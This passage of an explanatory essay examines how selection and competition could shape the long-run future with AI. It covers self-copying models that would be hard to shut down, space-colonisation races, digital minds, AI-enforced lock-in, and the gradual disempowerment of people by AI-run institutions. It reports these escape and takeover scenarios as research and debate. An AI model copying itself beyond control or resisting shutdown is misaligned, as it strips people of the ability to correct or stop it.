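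Anthropic similarly warns that a self-copying model, unlike ordinary malicious software, could work out how to use an unfamiliar device. It also says such a system would have no central off switch and would be "challenging to shut down", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). WannaCry had a kind of off switch, a web address that the program checked before spreading, and a security researcher largely halted it by registering that address.

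Boudry's comparison is more convincing about the defenders. They have more money and computing power than virus writers, and the owners of infected machines usually want to help them. Defenders would have these advantages even if viruses could learn. They could also use the most capable models, while a stolen network would probably run open ones. AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed models, so defenders might have only that long to find and fix the weaknesses that a new generation of models can exploit.

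## Would selection decide the long-run future?

Defenders with better models might contain self-copying AI for decades, but an advantage too small to notice in a decade can decide who is left after a million years. Broadly, the distant future could turn out a certain way because someone wanted that outcome and had the power to bring it about, as a farmer does with a wheat field. Otherwise it would be the result of selection, like a rainforest, which nobody planned and which consists of whatever outcompeted the rest.

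### Burning the cosmic commons

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out what selection might do to civilisations that spread through space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He imagines colonists who send out "seeds", small craft that land at an "oasis" such as a star, build a colony there and launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, because property rights would be hard to enforce against craft travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

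How fast a line of colonies multiplies depends on how many seeds each colony can afford and how many of them die on the way. In simplified form, Hanson gives the growth per generation as:

**G = resources at launch ÷ (cost of a seed × seeds launched per survivor)**

A line with a G below 1 dies out. If G is above 1, colonists could launch sooner or aim further, lose more seeds and still not die out. Those who did so would pull ahead of the rest. Colonists at the very front therefore launch sooner or aim further until G is exactly 1, when on average only one of the seeds leaving an oasis founds a new colony.

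For example, suppose a new colony has enough resources for one seed, its resources double every ten years, and half of the surviving seeds die with every light-year they travel. After 200 years the colony can launch about a million seeds, and one should survive a journey of 20 light-years. If seeds fly at half the speed of light, the frontier moves 20 light-years every 240 years. A more careful group that also waits 200 years but aims for stars 15 light-years away should have 32 surviving seeds per colony, but it moves only 15 light-years every 230 years. After a million years it is about 18,000 light-years behind the frontier, and others have taken the stars ahead of it.

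Colonists at the front therefore use whatever resources they can only to make seeds. They move on from an oasis when staying longer is no longer worth the delay, so they may leave much of it unused. Hanson expects few colonists to remain far behind the frontier, and suggests that a region they had passed through could look quiet and empty, much like our part of the galaxy.

He assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies choose their own strategies, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to take effect. *Space races*, a later analysis of fast settlement, questions the last assumption. It points out that short hops between settlements allow many generations, while its own long-range model has only a few. Crossing a billion light-years takes 50 million generations in hops of 20 light-years, but only ten in hops of 100 million light-years, which is little time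 for selection to change anyone's values.

### Work without enjoyment

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about how competition would change minds if people could copy them into computers and edit them. Minds that spend all their time earning money and making copies of themselves might replace those that also make time for friendship or music. They might also hand over parts of their thinking to more efficient software until the economy was full of intelligent activity but no one was conscious to enjoy it.

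Suppose a digital worker costs 100 units a year to run and earns 110 if it never stops working. The surplus pays for 10% more copies every year. A worker that spends a tenth of its time on music earns only 99, which doesn't cover its running costs. If competition then pushes the earnings from nonstop work down to 100, even a worker that takes a few minutes off each day will go out of business.

Some human tastes look wasteful even though they evolved under competition. Music and humour may have helped our ancestors attract mates by showing that they were healthy or clever. Bostrom doubts that this benefit would protect such tastes in future, because digital minds may be able to show what they can do in ways that use fewer resources.

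His prediction about consciousness depends on whether a mind can do the same work without it. If any system that can reflect on itself is conscious, competition for intelligent workers will also produce conscious ones. They might not enjoy their lives, since a worker driven by constant anxiety could be as productive as a contented one. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to say which outcome selection would favour.

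### The needs of hardware

According to another argument, AI systems would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people even if their first designers had given them kind goals. Its supporters, who include the writer Forrest Landry, call it substrate-needs convergence, where the "substrate" is the hardware that AI runs on. The argument concerns machinery that could maintain itself without people, including the mines, power stations and chip factories that supply its parts.

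These parts would vary, and some would have side effects that led to more parts like them. For example, a factory design that poisoned a river but made chips more cheaply might be used for more of the next generation of factories, even if no AI system had that pollution as a goal. Machines can also tolerate conditions that people can't. Chip-making involves melting silicon at about 1,400°C, and computers don't need breathable air or drinkable water. Supporters conclude that the machinery's surroundings would gradually change to suit machines, until people could no longer survive. They don't think greater intelligence would help, because a control system can measure and correct only a small part of what its machinery does to the world, while selection acts on all of it.

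Critics agree that there would be some pressure in this direction but deny that it must decide the outcome. They point out that many Hindus in India refuse to eat cattle, although the meat would be useful to them, and argue that AI systems might have a similarly lasting culture of leaving the living world alone. Supporters reply that the Hindu custom has lasted only a few thousand years, which is very short by evolutionary standards. They add that nearly all AI systems would have to show the same restraint, since a single expanding group could do the damage.

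The weak step in the argument is the inference that a control system must fail because it can't track everything. A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C without tracking every molecule of air. To protect people, a control system would have to find harmful changes and reverse them before they spread too far. Harmful factories, for example, would die out if each one led, on average, to fewer than one other before inspectors closed it. Supporters of the argument would have to show that even the best inspectors must eventually fail to close factories that quickly.

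Selection also needs variation, and digital systems can suppress variation far better than animals can. If copying gets one bit in a million wrong, a copy of a trillion-bit file would contain about a million errors. If the system keeps three independent copies and uses the majority value for each bit, the result should have about three errors. With five copies, the chance of any error is about one in 100,000.

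This protects a file from accidents, but a system that keeps learning also changes on purpose. Its written goals might stay the same while its interpretation of them changed. It would have a strong reason to check each change first, because a successor with different goals might undo what it was trying to achieve. The checks might still fail if the successor met conditions that nobody had thought to test.

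### Growing first and spending later

Goals that can be postponed can survive competition. While there is free territory to take, someone who wants to fill a galaxy with happy people can act exactly like someone who only wants more territory. Both put everything into growth, and they behave differently only when growth ends. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a version of this argument in 2013. In 2019 he described a related idea, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals and so keep roughly the share of influence they start with.

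Even those who don't wait may lose little. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year when it reinvests everything, and its growth rate falls in proportion to what it spends on other things.

| Share of output spent on other ends | Yearly growth | Years until it is half the size of a rival growing at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | About 3,500 |
| 10% | 1.8% | About 350 |
| 50% | 1% | About 70 |

Growth at 2% a year could hardly last for 3,500 years, because the rival would end up more than 10³⁰ times its original size. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If that grew by 2% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 1,500 years. By then, an economy that had always spent 1% on other things would still be about three-quarters the size of its rival. If growth were 20% a year, the rival would reach the same size in less than 170 years, and the other economy would again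 be about three-quarters as large. The loss depends mainly on how much growth is possible in total, not on how quickly it happens.

Unlike Bostrom's digital workers, these economies have plenty to spare. Spending a tenth of output on music would slow such an economy down, but a digital worker that did the same would not survive. A taste for music is therefore more likely to last while there is still room to grow than after a crowded market has removed the surplus.

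Carrying a goal might barely slow a space probe. A probe that can build a colony already needs a vast store of technical knowledge, and instructions about what to do after the race would add very little to it. If those instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be 0.01 light-years behind after travelling 10 billion light-years, a gap that light crosses in less than four days. Dust and accidents would make more difference than the instructions. The race also has an end, because the universe is expanding and the most distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach.

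Using resources along the way is riskier. In the earlier example of colonists launching seeds, those who kept back 1% of their resources at every stop would be about 50 light-years behind after a million years. That is more than two hops, so they would find the stars ahead of them occupied. They would do better to spend nothing on their own ends until the race was over. This would take great patience, because they would have to keep the same goal for more than 4,000 generations without acting on it. Error-checked machines might manage it more easily than people.

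### Goals that put their owners at a disadvantage

Some values restrict what a group can do during the race, and the group would have to give up those values to copy a rival's strategy. A group that refuses to lie or start wars can't use strategies that depend on either. A group that protects biological people has to defend bodies that need air, food and mild temperatures, while its rivals may have only machines to protect.

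Caution could matter even more. Suppose two civilisations live ten light-years apart and can both send probes at nearly the speed of light. One sends them at once, while the other spends 20 years discussing what to do with the stars. The first can reach every star before the second, including the second's own. If the second had also sent its probes at once, but they were slower by one part in a trillion, the difference in speed would barely have mattered.

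The hardest rival to match is one that values expansion for its own sake, which writers on the long-term future sometimes call a "locust". Suppose that burning all the fuel in a solar system would get the next probes to their destination a year earlier. A civilisation that wanted to live in that solar system would hesitate to do this, but a locust would have no other use for the fuel.

A treaty can prevent some of this waste. If two civilisations both want stars for later use, they do better to divide them in advance than to burn half of them in a race. A locust has little reason to sign, because it loses nothing it cares about when stars are burned. Hanson's race could therefore be wasteful because competitors failed to make an agreement that would have benefited them all, or because one of them doesn't want what the agreement would save. These two problems call for different solutions.

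How much a locust would take depends largely on whether a settled star is easy to defend. If its owners can hold it with 5% of its resources, they can use the rest as they like, but if they have to match every weapon an attacker builds, they may have almost nothing left. For illustration, if there is an 80% chance that defence is easy, and locusts take everything otherwise, the expected loss to locusts is 20%. Any such number is a guess, because nobody has fought a war of this kind.

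Locusts don't exist yet, but milder versions are easier to imagine, such as a company that pursues growth long after the money has stopped being useful to its owners. In an essay, Lumpenspace expects AI systems to move in this direction because competition turns useful means into ends. That argument is weaker for agents that can wait, since an agent that treats growth as a means can still grow as fast as one that treats it as an end.

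### Putting one power in charge

People might instead stop open competition before it determines the long-run future. Hanson (2008) says that how our descendants behave on the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but at larger scales living things mostly compete.

*What is a singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) considers the strongest form of coordination, in which a single agency makes the final decisions for the whole world and can prevent challenges to its authority. This agency, the singleton, might be a democratic world government, a dictator or an AI system. Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that may be impossible to solve in a world with many independent top-level powers.

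In his 2004 essay, Bostrom proposes that a singleton could change which traits are rewarded, which wouldn't require it to plan everybody's life. For example, it could tax those who put everything into growth until they grew no faster than people who spent a tenth of their income on music. Selection would continue, but spending on music would no longer be a disadvantage. The tax would work only if nobody could move beyond the singleton's reach, so the singleton would have to be in place before the fastest probes left.

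A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each century has practically no chance of lasting a million years. For an even chance, its risk of collapse would have to stay below about one in 14,000 per century. No human government has come close to being that stable. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make such stability possible. People grow old and their successors disagree with them, but an institution run by AI could store exact copies of its goals and of the minds that interpret them. It could restore these after an accident and keep checking its workers for disloyalty. They think such institutions could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

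The drawback of this remedy is that a bad regime could last just as long as a good one. Bostrom himself says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. If it were cruel, its victims would have no rival to flee to. Even a well-meaning one might preserve its founders' moral mistakes, as a permanent world government formed in 1700 might have preserved slavery.

Preventing locusts could also require intrusive powers. The government would have to know who could build self-copying probes and what kinds of minds people were creating, and be able to stop them. It might come to treat every experiment or new way of life as a threat. Competition would also continue inside the government. If departments received money according to the dangers they reported, those that exaggerated would grow, and nobody outside the government would have the power to correct them.

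Coordinating on fewer things might limit the damage. A treaty that banned only unrestrained expansion would leave people free to disagree about almost everything else, but it would still need inspectors and some way to punish cheats. The case for giving anyone such powers depends on how bad open competition would be, which depends on the same uncertain facts about defence, distance and the competitive disadvantage of carrying a goal.

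### Losing influence gradually

People could lose control to competition long before anyone leaves for another star. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without an AI system seizing power or copying itself illegally. Companies now serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems fill more of these roles, organisations will have less reason to care what people want.

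For example, suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If it later gets 90% from companies run largely by AI, the same strike would cost it very little. Some oil-rich governments already depend less on their citizens' work and can more easily ignore them. Cultural changes could add to the effect, as people spend more of their time with AI companions and let AI systems decide what they read. Kulveit and colleagues expect each loss of influence to make the others harder to reverse, because companies with more money can do more to shape laws and opinions.

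Competition could lead to a world run by machines even if nobody involved prefers one. An organisation that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, as in Hendrycks's advertising example.

Critics doubt that this would happen if developers learned to make each AI system do what its user wants. People would then have very capable advisers that could warn them they were losing influence and help them organise. Those who still owned shares in the companies might also grow wealthier even if nobody needed their work, though people without shares would not have that protection.

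Good advice doesn't remove competitive pressure. A loyal adviser may truthfully tell a manager that her company will fail unless she hands over more decisions to AI. If every manager gets the same advice, each can sensibly follow it and all can end up with less control than they wanted. But most people on both sides of such a contest would prefer a rule that slowed everyone down, so a treaty or a law could solve the problem. People would have to pass it while governments still depend on them.

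Ownership also protects people only while courts and police enforce it, and a government that no longer needed its citizens might stop enforcing it. The critics' optimism is therefore most convincing if citizens keep real power over the state, which Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

### Humans and AI as one unit

If people and AI systems came to depend on each other completely, selection might act on the two together. Rainey and Hochberg argue that they could become a single evolutionary individual, building on an earlier proposal in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023). That paper suggests that a society could start the process by requiring everybody to carry an AI device and giving each child one with algorithms copied from its parents' devices. If some combinations of person and device led to more children than others, those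 children would inherit both halves of the combination.

An experiment with bacteria illustrates how outside rules can make a mixed group evolve as a unit. Researchers put red and green bacteria together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from an even mixture and used each of the others to start two new ones. Rainey reports that red and green were still living together after 35 rounds. When the researchers chose the communities at random instead, the green bacteria took over every well because they grew faster.

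More recently, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) applied the idea to businesses. Companies compete but rarely produce offspring that closely resemble them, as Yudkowsky also argued. But if a company's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and hire new people to work with it. The market might then favour whichever combinations of business and AI produced the most faithful successors. Whether people kept their jobs could depend on how well they followed the system's instructions.

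Creating AI wouldn't guarantee people a leading role in their partnership with it. When two microbes merged to form the first complex cells, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have lost most of their genes. Rainey warns that humans, like the mitochondria, could become essential but subordinate.

The version that relies on families would be extremely slow. A human generation lasts about 25 years, while the leading models on OpenRouter change every few months, so the lead could change perhaps a hundred times in one generation. Few parents would want to pass on software that old, so inheritance would be weak unless a law required it. A business could copy its AI system and hire new staff within weeks, but the staff could refuse to work under the AI as long as they had other ways to earn a living.
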